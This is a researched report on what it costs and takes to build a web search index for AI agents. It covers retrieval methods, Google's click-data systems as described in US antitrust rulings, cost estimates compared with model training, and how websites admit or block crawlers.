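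This repetition should reduce the work of serving agents, because a search engine can save the results of a query and reuse them. But the saved results usually help only if the wording is identical. On one set of questions, Pezzuti and colleagues found that 12% of people's queries exactly repeated an earlier one in the same session, compared with only 5% of agents' queries. The rate depends heavily on the task, since Hua and Xiao saw 30.5% exact repeats from an agent that both teams tested. Reusing results for similar queries would save more work, but it could return the same pages to an agent that is trying a new approach.

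An AI agent needs the passage that contains the answer, whereas a person deciding what to click needs only a title and a line or two of text. Hua and Xiao ran 100 queries and fetched the top five pages for each. The model used a median of 7.1 kilobytes of text per query, but the software had to process 761 kilobytes of page code to get it, about 107 times as much. About 19% of the pages blocked the software. In a separate test on Wikipedia, searching an index of passages gave slightly better results than downloading ten whole pages and picking out the best parts, with 45.6% of answers correct against 42.7%. With a re-ranker, the figures were 50.0% and 49.3%. Hua and Xiao are proposing a network that would deliver passages, so they have a stake in this result, but the difference in the amount of data is too large to dismiss. A search engine that already stores the text can return passages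 directly, and the builders of a new one can design its index around them.

An agent can also wait longer than a person. If it spends ten seconds between searches, an engine that takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2 adds only 3% to the total time. But longer delays add up, because an agent usually has to read one set of results before it can choose the next query. Ten searches at two seconds each add 20 seconds to the answer. *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design* (2025) identifies this alternation between searching and reading as the fundamental cause of slow search agents. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), searches and other steps outside the language model took up most of the time in five of the ten applications tested.

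A slower search can still save time if it finds better pages. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* reports that a better re-ranker reduced an agent's average number of searches on a set of health questions to 2.9, down from between 3.2 and 3.4. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) likewise found that re-ranking led to more correct answers from fewer searches.

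It is less clear whether agents need embeddings. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test with 830 difficult questions and about 100,000 documents, found that every agent did better with a strong embedding model than with BM25, and that most of the commercial models needed one to three fewer searches. Hsu and colleagues then repeated the test with a better-tuned BM25 and let the agent look through up to 1,000 results instead of five. GPT-5's accuracy with BM25 rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% it had reached with embeddings. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%.

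The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents with embeddings still saw only five results per search, but other work supports the same conclusion. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* found that BM25 on short passages beat embeddings in most cases, and in *SAGE* (2026) it was much better on short factual questions with one of the agents tested. This is probably because an agent can make up for BM25's main weakness by trying "boiler fails to ignite" when "heating won't start" finds nothing. A company with a small budget could therefore begin with an inverted index and add embeddings later.

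However, these tests used tiny collections. Hsu and colleagues retrieved 1,000 results, about 1% of all the documents. In an index of 100 billion pages, 1,000 results are one page in every 100 million, so the engine's ranking matters far more.

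## Ranking results and the value of user data

BM25, embeddings and re-rankers all score a page by its text, which often isn't enough. Two pages about boiler fault E119 may match a query equally well, even though one explains the repair and the other copies a few lines of it to attract advertising. People who open the copy soon leave it. A search engine that records this can rank the useful page higher for the next person.

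User-interaction data is the record of what people searched for, clicked, lingered on and abandoned. In its 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, the US court found that Google uses this data at every stage of search. The data helps Google find new sites, schedule crawling, choose what to keep in the index and rank results.

More users therefore produce more data, which improves the results and attracts more users. Advertising strengthens this loop. Google learns which adverts people click and which they scroll past, so it can target adverts better and earn more from each search. It uses part of that income to pay browser companies and phone makers to make Google the default search engine, which brings in more queries.

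### What a click can show

Clicks are cheap and plentiful, but they are a biased measure of quality, because people click what is near the top. A common way to correct for this treats a click as two events:

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at the result × chance that the user wants it after looking

Suppose 80% of users look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth. The first gets a click in 40% of searches and the fifth in 15%. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who looked gives 50% for the first result and 75% for the fifth, so the fifth is probably the better page and should move up.

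The hard part is estimating how many people looked at each result. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the estimate tends to go wrong when a search engine already ranks well. The best pages are then at the top, so it is hard to tell whether people click them because they are good or because they come first. Pages lower down may get no clicks because nobody looked at them, but a model trained on the click records learns to treat them as irrelevant.

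Click rates are also unreliable when they are based on few searches. If a quarter of all users would click a certain page, an estimate of that rate from ten searches will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 searches, the error is about 0.4 points. A small search engine can collect 10,000 searches for "weather" quickly, but it may wait years for ten searches about E119.

### Navboost, Glue and RankEmbed

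The court records describe three Google systems that depend on this data. Navboost is the simplest. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, called it a "memorization system" and "just a giant table". For each query, it adds up what users did with the web results Google showed them. If most people who searched for "boiler E119" clicked one forum post and stayed there, the table contains that fact the next time someone types the query.

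Google builds Navboost from 13 months of queries and clicks by users worldwide. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

Glue extends the same idea to everything else on the results page, such as maps, images and boxes of facts. The court called its data a "super query log". The log has four kinds of information:

- the query's text and language, with the user's location and type of device
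- the ten web links and any other features that Google showed, in their order
- the user's clicks, the results the pointer hovered over, and the time spent on the page
- Google's interpretation of the query, including spelling corrections and the most important words

A table of past queries doesn't help with a query that nobody has typed before. For those, Google uses RankEmbed and its later version, RankEmbedBERT, which are deep-learning models that use embeddings to match queries with pages by meaning. Google trains them on a sample from 70 days of search logs and on scores from people it employs to rate results. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president, testified that RankEmbedBERT had a very strong effect and helped most with long-tail queries.

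Google therefore uses clicks in two ways. Navboost stores what users clicked for a particular query, while RankEmbed learns from examples how queries and pages match in general. The second use needs far less data. RankEmbed trains on about a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, yet gives better results.

Some of Google's other important signals hardly depend on user data. Its measure of a page's quality comes mostly from the page itself, and one part of that measure, PageRank, scores a page by how many pages link to it and how important those pages are. Any company with a large crawl can compute something like PageRank. Google's popularity signal is harder to copy because it seems to combine the number of links with records of which pages people visit in Google's Chrome browser. The evidence at trial was too limited for the court to say how much each contributes.

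### The 80–20 problem

People in the industry talk of an "80–20 problem". Building an index that can answer 80% of queries is expensive, but a company can do it in the short to medium term. Gabriel Weinberg, head of the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified in 2025 that "you can get to an 80/20 pretty quickly". The other 20% are long-tail queries, which need specific and often obscure pages.

Users of a search engine that answers 80% of queries would notice its failures every day. If each query has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, someone who makes ten searches has only an 11% chance of getting a good answer to all of them. People who run into failures that often will keep Google as a second search engine, so Google will get the rare queries and the data that comes with them.

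OpenAI was aiming to answer roughly 80% of ChatGPT's queries from its own index, a figure it used as a rule of thumb. The rest depend on little-known sources that, as Turley testified, OpenAI may not know about. Google can learn which obscure pages people want from its users' rare queries and the clicks that follow them. The court found that Google sees rare queries orders of magnitude more often than Bing does.

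Weinberg told the court that Google's user-interaction data would probably speed up DuckDuckGo's work on large indexes by years, especially for the long tail. Both he and Turley wanted the court to order Google to share data, so they had reason to stress how much they needed it. The court ordered Google to share some data, including the data behind Glue and RankEmbed, but not the models themselves.

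Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, had a different interest, since Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. The judge asked him what it would take for a competitor to challenge Google for that position. Cue did not think any existing general search engine could do it, but he thought an AI product might. He said the AI companies' language models were already very good and only the search index was holding them back: "They have to get better at the search index part."

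The court also found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over its rivals on tests of factual accuracy and other technical benchmarks. This doesn't fit well with Cue's explanation, because if the index were the only thing holding chatbots back, Google's own chatbot should have been clearly ahead in 2025. Part of the reason may be that Gemini uses FastSearch, which gives lower-quality results than Google Search. Such tests may also contain few of the obscure questions for which a large index matters most. Even so, the finding suggests that a chatbot with a smaller index could do about as well as Google's on many questions.

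### How much more data is worth

Google has long argued that the benefit of extra user data falls off quickly. If that is true, a newcomer that can never match Google's data might still get by with a tenth or a hundredth of it.

The most detailed public estimate comes from Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They randomly selected 43,991 search terms with no record on Bing in the year to January 2022, and followed every search for them over the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result. They avoided comparing an easy query such as "facebook.com" with a hard one by following the same terms from their first searches.

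One problem remained. People may click less on a news story as it gets older, even if Bing's results improve. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in click-through rate that came from a new page taking the top position. Their estimate of the gain after n searches for a term is

gain = 0.0056 × (n^0.0542 − 1) ÷ 0.0542

which is close to a logarithm. It gives the following gains over the first search:

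| Searches for the term | Gain in click-through rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 | 6.7 points |

Each tenfold increase adds between one and two points, so more data keeps helping, but the value of each additional search falls sharply. The first nine extra searches add 1.4 points, while going from 4.7 to 6.7 takes 9,000 more. This supports Google's argument for popular queries, where Bing already has plenty of data, but the argument is less convincing for rare ones. Over 12 months, more than 38.7% of searches on Bing were for terms that people searched for fewer than 100 times.

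Earlier studies found gains of a similar size. According to Allcott and colleagues, He and colleagues (2017) found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the click-through rate by about 2 percentage points, while the formula gives 1.5. Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5 points between the first search and the 5,000th, while the formula gives 6.1.

The team then estimated that if Bing had Google's data as well as its own, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, which is 13 more clicks on the top result in every 1,000 searches. That is a real improvement, though many users might not notice it.

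Sharing the data would affect market share even less. The court, citing an earlier version of the study, put the effect at roughly one percent. In the January 2026 version, sharing the data leaves Google's share of US desktop searches at 88.9% after rounding. Even if every user paid attention and knew how good each search engine was, less than half a percentage point of market share would move from Google to Bing.

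This is partly because users respond weakly to quality. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, the researchers paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, and for some of these they secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. These users noticed that the results were less relevant, yet Bing's later share among them was only 3.4 points lower, with a standard error of 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. Experience with Bing mattered more, as a third of those who accepted payment to switch kept using it when the payments ended, and many said it was better than they had expected.

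These findings suggest that two links are weak in the loop from users to data to quality and back to users. More data improves Bing only a little, and better search results bring in few new users. However, the experiment tested only two weeks of worse rankings, so it can't show what happens when people find over several years that one search engine keeps failing on unusual questions.

Another of the court's reasons for caution was that the study covers only desktop computers. Bing is the default on many desktops, and its quality there is comparable to Google's. On phones, Bing handles 1.3% of US queries, compared with Google's 94.9%, and its results are much worse. Google's data might therefore help Bing more on phones and cause a larger shift in market share.

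The method may also miss some of what a rival would learn from Google's data. Allcott and colleagues measured how Bing improves as it learns from its users' choices among pages already in its index. Google's records would also include clicks on pages missing from that index. For a long-tail query, the address of one such page could be more useful than a thousand further clicks on the wrong ones. The estimate is a reasonable guide to how much additional click data would help an established search engine rank its pages, but it probably understates how much the data would help a new company with a small index.

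Experts also disagree about how the benefit of additional data changes as a search engine gets more of it. The court accepted testimony that a small search engine would improve at an increasing rate as it gained data, until at some point the gains began to shrink. In the Bing data, each search adds less than the one before from the start. If that holds generally, a newcomer needs far less than Google's 13 months of data to get most of the benefit, provided the data covers enough different queries.

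### Language models as a substitute for clicks

Language models might make clicks less important. They can judge whether a page answers a question, reword a query that failed, and produce examples for training a ranking model. A company with a strong language model but few users could then skip much of the slow work of collecting clicks.

Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, makes an economic version of this argument in its paper *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?* Developers train language models on text before anyone uses them, so the models do not need many users to become good. Bruegel concludes that this avoids a winner-take-all market, and that competing chatbots might even crowd out a search monopoly under certain conditions.

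Evidence from the trial supports the first step. Google considered using its search data in the initial training of Gemini but decided the benefit was not worth the cost, and witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies don't use such data for this purpose either. Google does use some search data afterwards to train a model that writes AI Overviews, but nobody established at trial what kind of data it uses or how much the data helps.

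The conclusion is harder to accept, because a chatbot still needs an index, and Bruegel itself counts web indexes among the bottlenecks to entering the market. The court found in 2024 that language models had reduced the need for user data in search but had not replaced it. For example, better language understanding let Google use a hundredth of the data for RankEmbed, but Google still trains it on clicks.

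Yu and colleagues, whose team included researchers from the Chinese search company Baidu, tested whether relevance labels from a language model could replace real clicks as training data. They trained ranking models on each, using a public dataset and one from Baidu. The models trained on clicks did better on frequent queries, while those trained on the language model's labels did better on queries of middle and low frequency, where a new search engine most needs help.

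Models trained on clicks were better at identifying which of several relevant pages people trust, because users respond to a site's authority and quality as well as its text. Models trained on labels were better at matching the meaning of a query with that of a page, and at separating relevant pages from irrelevant ones. Click records contain few clearly irrelevant pages, since a good search engine rarely shows any. When the researchers added some to the training data, the models trained on clicks improved, while those trained on labels could get worse at fine distinctions among relevant pages.

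Combining clicks and labels worked best. The more successful of two methods weighted them by how common the query was, which improved rankings at every level of query frequency. A company with both a strong language model and many users therefore still has an advantage over one with only the model.

The labels were remarkably cheap. The team used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to label about 2.6 million pairs of queries and pages. Labelling one pair at a time took 52 hours on eight GPUs. Giving the model a query with its whole list of up to ten results took 7.6 hours and produced better rankings. At the researchers' price of $0.80 per GPU per hour, the faster method costs

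8 GPUs × 7.6 hours × $0.80 ≈ $49

At the same rate, labelling ten results for each of a billion queries would cost about $187,000, which is trivial for a company that trains large language models. A newer model would probably give better labels.

But the experiment had an advantage that a new company would lack. The lists came from the logs of working search engines, and the researchers gave them to the language model in their original order. They expected a well-ordered list to produce better labels. Some of the labels' apparent quality may therefore have come from the search engines' rankings, which years of clicks had helped to improve. A new company would have to label the results of its own weaker engine.

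It would also need realistic queries to label. A language model can invent plausible ones, and a popular chatbot receives millions of real ones a day, so finding queries is easier for OpenAI than for a start-up. Judging a page's authority is harder, because a spam page can contain an answer that looks good. Yu and colleagues list false positives, pages wrongly marked as relevant, as the main difficulty with labels from language models. Links can make up for some of the missing click data, as PageRank did for Google when it had few users.

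Labels are also no help with a page that the crawler never found, whereas Google's click records may contain its address.

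## What an index costs compared with training a language model

Many companies that spend heavily on language models still buy their search results from someone else, even though each part of an index looks affordable on its own. One fast network connection can carry the traffic for a monthly crawl of 100 billion pages, a few hundred machines can store the text and embeddings, and a language model can label results for a billion queries for under $200,000.

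### A yearly budget for an index

The estimate below covers indexes of 1 billion, 30 billion and 400 billion pages. The largest is about the size of Google's index in 2020, according to the best public figure. The prices are round assumptions for rented cloud machines, and a company that owns its machines could pay less.

- **Crawling:** 24 downloads a year for each page in the index. Half of these are monthly refreshes, and half go on pages that the company then throws away. Each download, including running the page's scripts, takes two seconds on one processor core, at 3 cents an hour.
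- **Storage:** an archive of the downloaded pages, at 100 kilobytes a page and 2 cents per gigabyte per month.
- **Embedding:** ten passages per page, embedded four times a year because pages change. An A100 GPU processes 392 passages a second and costs $1 an hour.
- **Serving:** one machine with 40 terabytes of solid-state storage for every billion pages, at $5 an hour, with three copies of everything.
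- **Staff:** 10, 100 and 1,000 people, at $500,000 each including overheads.
- **Licences:** $1 million, $20 million and $200 million for data that a crawler can't collect.

| Yearly cost, $ million | 1 billion pages | 30 billion pages | 400 billion pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 0.4 | 12 | 160 |
| Storage | 0.02 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Embedding | 0.03 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Serving | 0.1 | 4 | 53 |
| Staff | 5 | 50 | 500 |
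| Licences | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| **Total** | **about 7** | **about 88** | **about 934** |

Staff and licences make up three quarters of the total cost even for the largest index. These two estimates are also the least certain, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The budget includes licences because some of what people search for, such as live flight data and hotel availability, isn't on the open web. By 2020 Microsoft had more than 100 partners supplying such data to Bing, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024). A large search engine can often get data in exchange for sending visitors to the supplier's site, but a small one may have to pay. One supplier asked Bing for a financial commitment because Bing sent it too little traffic, and the partnership ended. An online travel company refused to share its data with Bing.

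Two of the machine costs, crawling and serving, can grow quickly. Refreshing all 400 billion pages daily instead of monthly would raise the crawling bill from $160 million to about $2.5 billion, so knowing which pages to revisit saves money. The cost of serving depends on the number of queries. If each copy of the index handles 1,000 queries a second, three copies can answer an average of 86 million queries a day and still have two thirds of their capacity free for peaks and breakdowns. Google answers billions of queries a day. At five billion a day, serving the largest index would cost about $3 billion a year, unless the company reused saved results or searched a small tier of popular pages first.

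### The price of a training run

Companies rarely publish what it costs to train a model, but the main expense is renting or owning GPUs. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 recent GPUs for 100 days, at $2 an hour each:

100,000 GPUs × 100 days × 24 hours × $2 = $480 million

A run five times as large would cost $2.4 billion. An AI company also needs GPUs for experiments, failed runs and answering users, so the final run is only part of its spending on computing. Renting 500,000 such GPUs for a year costs about $8.8 billion.

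By this estimate, the yearly cost of an index of 30 billion pages is less than a fifth of the cost of one training run, and about 1% of the larger company's computing bill. An index of 400 billion pages costs about as much as two training runs, or 11% of that bill. A leading AI company could therefore pay for a large index if it wanted one badly enough. A start-up could probably afford an index of a billion pages.

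### What Google, Apple and Microsoft say search costs

The figures from the US antitrust case are much higher than those in the table, partly because they cover whole search engines. The people who produced them also had different reasons for doing so.

In late 2020, Google worked out what Apple would have to spend to compete with it. It estimated that reproducing its search infrastructure would take about $20 billion. If Apple needed only half as much, it would spend $10 billion to get started and a further $4 billion a year on infrastructure. Even with only a third of Google's engineering and product management costs, Apple would still pay $7 billion a year, more than 40% of its entire research and development spending in 2019. (The court doesn't make clear whether the $7 billion includes the $4 billion.)

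This looks like a business analysis and not a legal argument, although the government sued Google in October of that year. It probably gives a good estimate of the cost of copying Google, but it may be a poor guide to what a newcomer would need, because Google based it on a scaled-down version of its own infrastructure.

Apple estimated a similar cost for itself, $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on developing search. Replacing Google with its own engine would also have meant giving up Google's payments to be the default in Safari, which were about $20 billion in 2022, as Slashdot's *Apple Explains Why It Doesn't Plan To Build a Search Engine* notes. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive, later told the court that a search engine would take capital and employees away from other work, and that the rapid development of AI made the investment "economically risky". When he testified,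 Apple stood to lose Google's payments if the court banned them, so it had an interest in showing that it would not compete with Google even without them.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company had invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, or about $5 billion a year. He was testifying against Microsoft's main competitor in search, and showing that the market was hard to enter helped the case. The total covers more than an index, and Microsoft has earned some of it back. Bing's revenue from search and news advertising was $11.6 billion in 2022.

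According to its own accounts, Google spent $8.4 billion on running search in 2020 and another $11.1 billion on its search advertising business, not counting what it paid browser companies and phone makers. Bing's revenue from search adverts that year was $7.7 billion, less than Google spent on running search alone.

The table's largest index would cost about $3.9 billion a year if it answered five billion queries a day, a little under half of Google's $8.4 billion. The difference could be because Google stores petabytes of user data, runs expensive ranking models, and shows far more than web links. According to an exhibit at the trial, searching the web and videos together costs about five times as much as searching the web alone.

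Google (2026) gave a much vaguer figure in its appeal against the judgment, saying that developing the index took "billions of dollars" for the technical infrastructure alone. It cited the 2024 ruling, but the court was discussing the infrastructure of a whole search engine in that passage, and the index is only one part of that. Google now wants to show how much it would lose by sharing the index. At the 2023 trial, it had an interest in making search look cheaper to enter, and it pointed to two small companies, Neeva and DuckDuckGo, that had entered the market for far less than the government's estimates.

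The court was not persuaded by those examples. It concluded that hundreds of millions of dollars was "just the opening ante" and that winning a meaningful share of the market would take billions. Both amounts are at least twice the table's yearly figures for 30 billion and 400 billion pages, partly because the court was counting the cost of a whole search engine, not only its index.

### Why a model is the easier investment

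An AI company with a few hundred million dollars to spend can expect to earn it back more easily by training a better model than by building an index.

A company can train a language model on a small, filtered part of the web, and researchers have published most of the basic methods. It can sell the same model to programmers, translators, lawyers and people who want help with an essay, and many of those uses don't require a web search. The model does go out of date, and competitors soon release better ones, but the company can sell it as a finished product as soon as training ends.

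An index is never finished, because its pages go out of date every day. It also has to include obscure pages that hardly anyone visits, and its ranking improves as people use it, so it is at its worst when it is new. An index usually earns money from adverts beside search results, but most searches don't attract any. About 80% of Google's queries, such as how to perform CPR, show no commercial intent, and Google earns nothing from them. The other 20% bring in nearly all the money. Google's advertising revenue was $146 billion worldwide in 2021.

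Those profits also depend on having an advertising business, which takes years to build. Google says in its appeal brief that Microsoft once offered Apple 100% of the revenue from search adverts if Apple made Bing the default in Safari. Apple expected to earn less from that deal than from its share of Google's revenue, because users would abandon Bing and Google made more money from each query. A new search engine would have fewer users than Bing and no advertisers.

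John Giannandrea, who ran machine learning at Apple, wrote in an internal document that no better search engine had appeared because venture capitalists would not fund one, "even though it's a lucrative business". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called search Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone".

### Fixed costs and the natural monopoly

In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second set in the same street would double the cost of digging without delivering any more water. An index is similar in that a company pays for most of it before anyone searches.

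For the index of 400 billion pages, everything except serving comes to $881 million a year, however many people use it. Serving adds about 0.167 cents per query. (The court found that one additional query costs Google almost nothing, which fits.) The cost of a search therefore depends mainly on how many other searches share the fixed cost:

| Queries a year | Fixed cost per query | Total cost per query |
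|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 8.8 cents | 9.0 cents |
| 100 billion | 0.88 cents | 1.05 cents |
| 1,000 billion | 0.088 cents | 0.255 cents |

Suppose a search engine earns 10 cents from each commercial query, and one query in five is commercial, for an average of 2 cents per query. At 10 billion queries a year, it takes in $200 million and spends about $900 million. At 1,000 billion, it takes in $20 billion and spends $2.5 billion. It needs about 130 million queries a day to break even.

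On these numbers, a small company can't support a Google-sized index through advertising, but two large companies could. If they shared the 1,000 billion queries equally, they would spend $3.4 billion a year between them, instead of the $2.5 billion one company would spend. They could easily afford the extra $881 million in a market worth $20 billion, and it might not be wasted. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google, told the court that what looks like duplicated effort helps drive competition, because companies working separately come up with different products.

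Fixed costs are therefore a weak explanation for Google's 90% market share. They matter more in combination with the feedback loop in which users generate data that improves results, which attracts more users. Google also pays to keep its users. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told the appeals court that by 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for default positions in browsers and on phones, almost four times all its other search costs combined. (That would put the other costs at about $7 billion, less than the $8.4 billion in the 2024 ruling for 2020, so the two figures probably don't count the same things.) Building a second index would cost a competitor far less than outbidding Google for those positions.

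### Building or buying

A company that only needs search results can pay a supplier for each query instead of building an index. Prices vary widely, but at half a cent each, an AI start-up that makes a million searches a day would pay about $1.8 million a year. Its own index of 30 billion pages would cost more than $80 million and would probably give worse results.

Building becomes cheaper when the savings on each query cover the fixed cost:

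queries needed = fixed cost ÷ (price of a bought query − cost of serving one)

An index of 30 billion pages has a fixed cost of $84 million and costs about 0.01 cents per query to serve, so a company needs about 47 million searches a day to justify building it. For 400 billion pages, it needs about 720 million. Very few AI products search that often. Chatbots that send several queries for each question need fewer questions to reach these volumes, which helps explain why OpenAI is building an index while most smaller companies are not.

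For *Search Wars*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) spoke to more than 30 customers of search suppliers on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is looking for start-ups to back in this field. They found that most organisations expected to rely on outside suppliers, because an index is costly and complicated to maintain unless a company operates on a massive scale. One team building an AI model decided that its engineers' time was better spent on other improvements to its product.

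An established company can reach the same conclusion. Yahoo had hundreds of millions of users in 1998, the year Google was founded. By 2009 it had stopped crawling the web and arranged for Bing to supply its results. This saved Yahoo the cost of an index but left it dependent on Microsoft.

A company can also combine its own index with licensed results. Neeva, which a former Google search executive founded, began by licensing Bing's results for every query. By 2022 it answered about 60% of queries from its own systems and bought results for the rest. This approach lets a company start with the easy queries and pay for results on the obscure ones, where its own index is weakest. But it saves less than it seems to, because the company still pays the fixed costs of its own index and can't drop the supplier until it can answer the hard queries too.

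So a company can reasonably spend billions on a model and still buy its search results from a supplier. Bought results cost little at first and are good from the first day. The main risk is that the supplier raises the price or ends the contract.

### Whether the barrier is falling

The machines are already a small part of the cost and may get cheaper. Exa, which sells search to AI developers, runs 144 H200 GPUs, according to Cui and colleagues. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $2.5 million a year. Even at the speed of older A100s, they could embed ten passages from each of 30 billion pages in about two months. The programmer Wilson Lin built a much smaller engine alone. Better scheduling can also reduce the cost of crawling. Tavily and Valyu, which also sell search, train models to predict when a page needs another visit, so a crawler might check a shop's prices every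 hour and never revisit an old blog post.

Halving every machine cost for the largest index would reduce its total by only about an eighth. AI agents could save more, because staff are the largest cost in the table and agents can write and maintain much of the software. If agents let the company manage with half the people, the total would fall by more than a quarter, before counting the cost of running the agents. Embeddings and language models also reduce the amount of click data a company needs to rank results well.

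Selling one index to many customers may matter most for a newcomer. A supplier with a 30-billion-page index and one customer making 10 million searches a day would take in $18 million a year at half a cent per query, far below its costs. With ten such customers, it would take in about $180 million and spend about $88 million. It would also earn something from every query, whereas Google earns only from commercial ones. This weakens the argument that an index needs a huge advertising business to fund it.

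The estimate assumes a stable price, but competition may lower it. Cui and colleagues heard from customers that the leading suppliers offer similar products and compete mainly on speed, price and ease of use. At a tenth of a cent, the same ten customers would bring in only $37 million. Some suppliers use other companies' indexes, so there may be fewer indexes than suppliers.

The judge in the antitrust case changed his view of AI between his two rulings. In August 2024 he wrote that AI might fundamentally alter search one day, "but not anytime soon". A year later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) described AI technologies as possible "game changers", although no new company had yet entered the search market and no existing competitor had taken market share from Google.

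Cheaper machines and software leave several other costs and obstacles in place. Websites can still block a crawler or limit how fast it visits, and owners still set the price of licences. Google's click records were not for sale before the court ordered Google to share some of them. A company funded by advertising still has to find advertisers, and one that offers a search engine to the public still has to reach users.

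Neeva shows how much that last problem matters. It raised enough money, hired experienced people, and built a crawler, an index and a ranking system that relied heavily on AI, but it closed its search engine in May 2023. Google blamed Neeva's decision to charge a subscription instead of showing adverts. Neeva's founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, testified that it failed because it could not attract enough regular users, and that it could not even become one of the default options in the major browsers. The court accepted that the subscription contributed to the failure but found that the lack of access to browsers and phones had also contributed significantly.

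## Permission to crawl and copy websites

A company that can pay for the machines and staff still needs site owners to let its crawler in. Most owners want Google's crawler to visit because Google sends them readers. They have less reason to admit a new company's crawler, which uses their servers' capacity and may bring them no readers. If chatbots use the pages it collects, their answers may replace visits to the site.

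### What a website can enforce

Robots.txt is the weakest control. A newspaper can use the file to allow Googlebot, ask OpenAI's GPTBot to stay away and ask every crawler to skip its archive. *Google's AI advantage*, which Palmieri and Hufnagel wrote for Cloudflare, points out that crawlers can ignore these instructions. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers. A page can also carry a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines to leave it out of their indexes, but they can ignore that too.

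A firewall can block crawlers by checking each request before the website answers and rejecting some based on the visitor's name, network address or behaviour. Cloudflare delivers pages for nearly 20% of the internet, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, so its default settings affect many sites whose owners never wrote a rule. Firewalls work well against crawlers that identify themselves accurately, but crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers are harder to spot, and rules strict enough to catch them may also block readers.

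A paywall protects only the text that the server holds back. Some newspapers send the whole article to every browser and use a script to hide it until the reader subscribes, so a crawler can copy the text without paying. Sending only the first two paragraphs is much safer, but then search engines can't index the rest unless the publisher makes an exception for them.

With payment per crawl, a website charges a crawler for a page instead of refusing access. The server sends the price, and the crawler either pays or leaves. Cloudflare has announced a tool that lets its customers charge visitors they choose, human or automated, for pages and datasets. Charging works only if a firewall blocks crawlers that don't pay, because a crawler that can take the page for free has no reason to pay.

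Cloudflare's new default settings allow crawlers for search but block those for AI training and AI agents. This causes few problems for a company that only builds an index. It causes more for an AI search product, because a chatbot might find a page in an index and then be unable to open it. An index that returns stored passages avoids this problem.

A crawler with several purposes has to meet the strictest rule that applies to any of them, and Cloudflare counts Googlebot and Bingbot as multi-purpose crawlers. Taken literally, this would block Googlebot from any site that refuses AI training, which few site owners could accept.

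### How much more of the web Google sees

Cloudflare counts how many of the pages in a sample from its network each crawler manages to download. Search Engine Journal reported the results for October and November 2025, and Palmieri and Hufnagel gave newer ones, also covering two months, in January 2026:

| Crawler | Share of pages, Oct–Nov 2025 | Googlebot's lead, Oct–Nov 2025 | Googlebot's lead, newer sample |
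|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 11.6% | – | – |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 3.6% | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 2.6% | 4.5 times | 3.3 times |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 2.4% | 4.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.4% | 4.8 times | 3.0 times |
| PerplexityBot | 0.06% | 193 times | 167 times |

Google's lead over OpenAI and Anthropic shrank considerably between the two samples. The samples may not be fully comparable, but OpenAI's crawling had already been growing quickly. Its GPTBot crawler's share of AI and search crawler traffic rose from 4.7% in July 2024 to 11.7% a year later, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*.

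The Decoder's *Google gathers triple OpenAI's AI data through its search monopoly* reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, blames the gap on the way Google links its search crawler to its collection of data for AI. Among customers of Cloudflare's blocking tool, nearly seven times as many sites blocked other popular AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. But these customers had chosen a tool for controlling AI crawlers, so the ratio doesn't show what share of all websites would block a new crawler.

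Blocking also can't explain most of the gap in the table. Site owners seldom block Bingbot, yet it crawls less than a third as many pages as Googlebot. They block GPTBot and ClaudeBot far more often, but both crawl more pages than Bingbot. How much a company chooses to crawl seems to matter more than how often sites block it. PerplexityBot's tiny share is probably also due to a small crawling operation. GPTBot's row is a poor guide to the size of OpenAI's search index, because GPTBot gathers training data and OpenAI uses a separate crawler for search.

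Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures, because it sells blocking and wants regulators to make Google split up its crawler. In Hua and Xiao's small independent test, about 19% of pages blocked the software, which gives some idea of the effect of refusals. If those blocks fell at random, all five top pages would be blocked for only about one query in 4,000. For a long-tail query that only one page can answer, the chance of that page being blocked would be about 19%. Refusals therefore do the most harm on long-tail queries, where a newcomer's index is already weakest.

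### Why publishers admit Google

Google has about 90% of the search market in the UK as well, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let it crawl their pages for search. Google uses the same pages for AI Overviews and for AI Mode, which gives longer written answers. A publisher that blocks Googlebot disappears from Google's results, whereas it loses little by blocking OpenAI's GPTBot and can then ask OpenAI for money.

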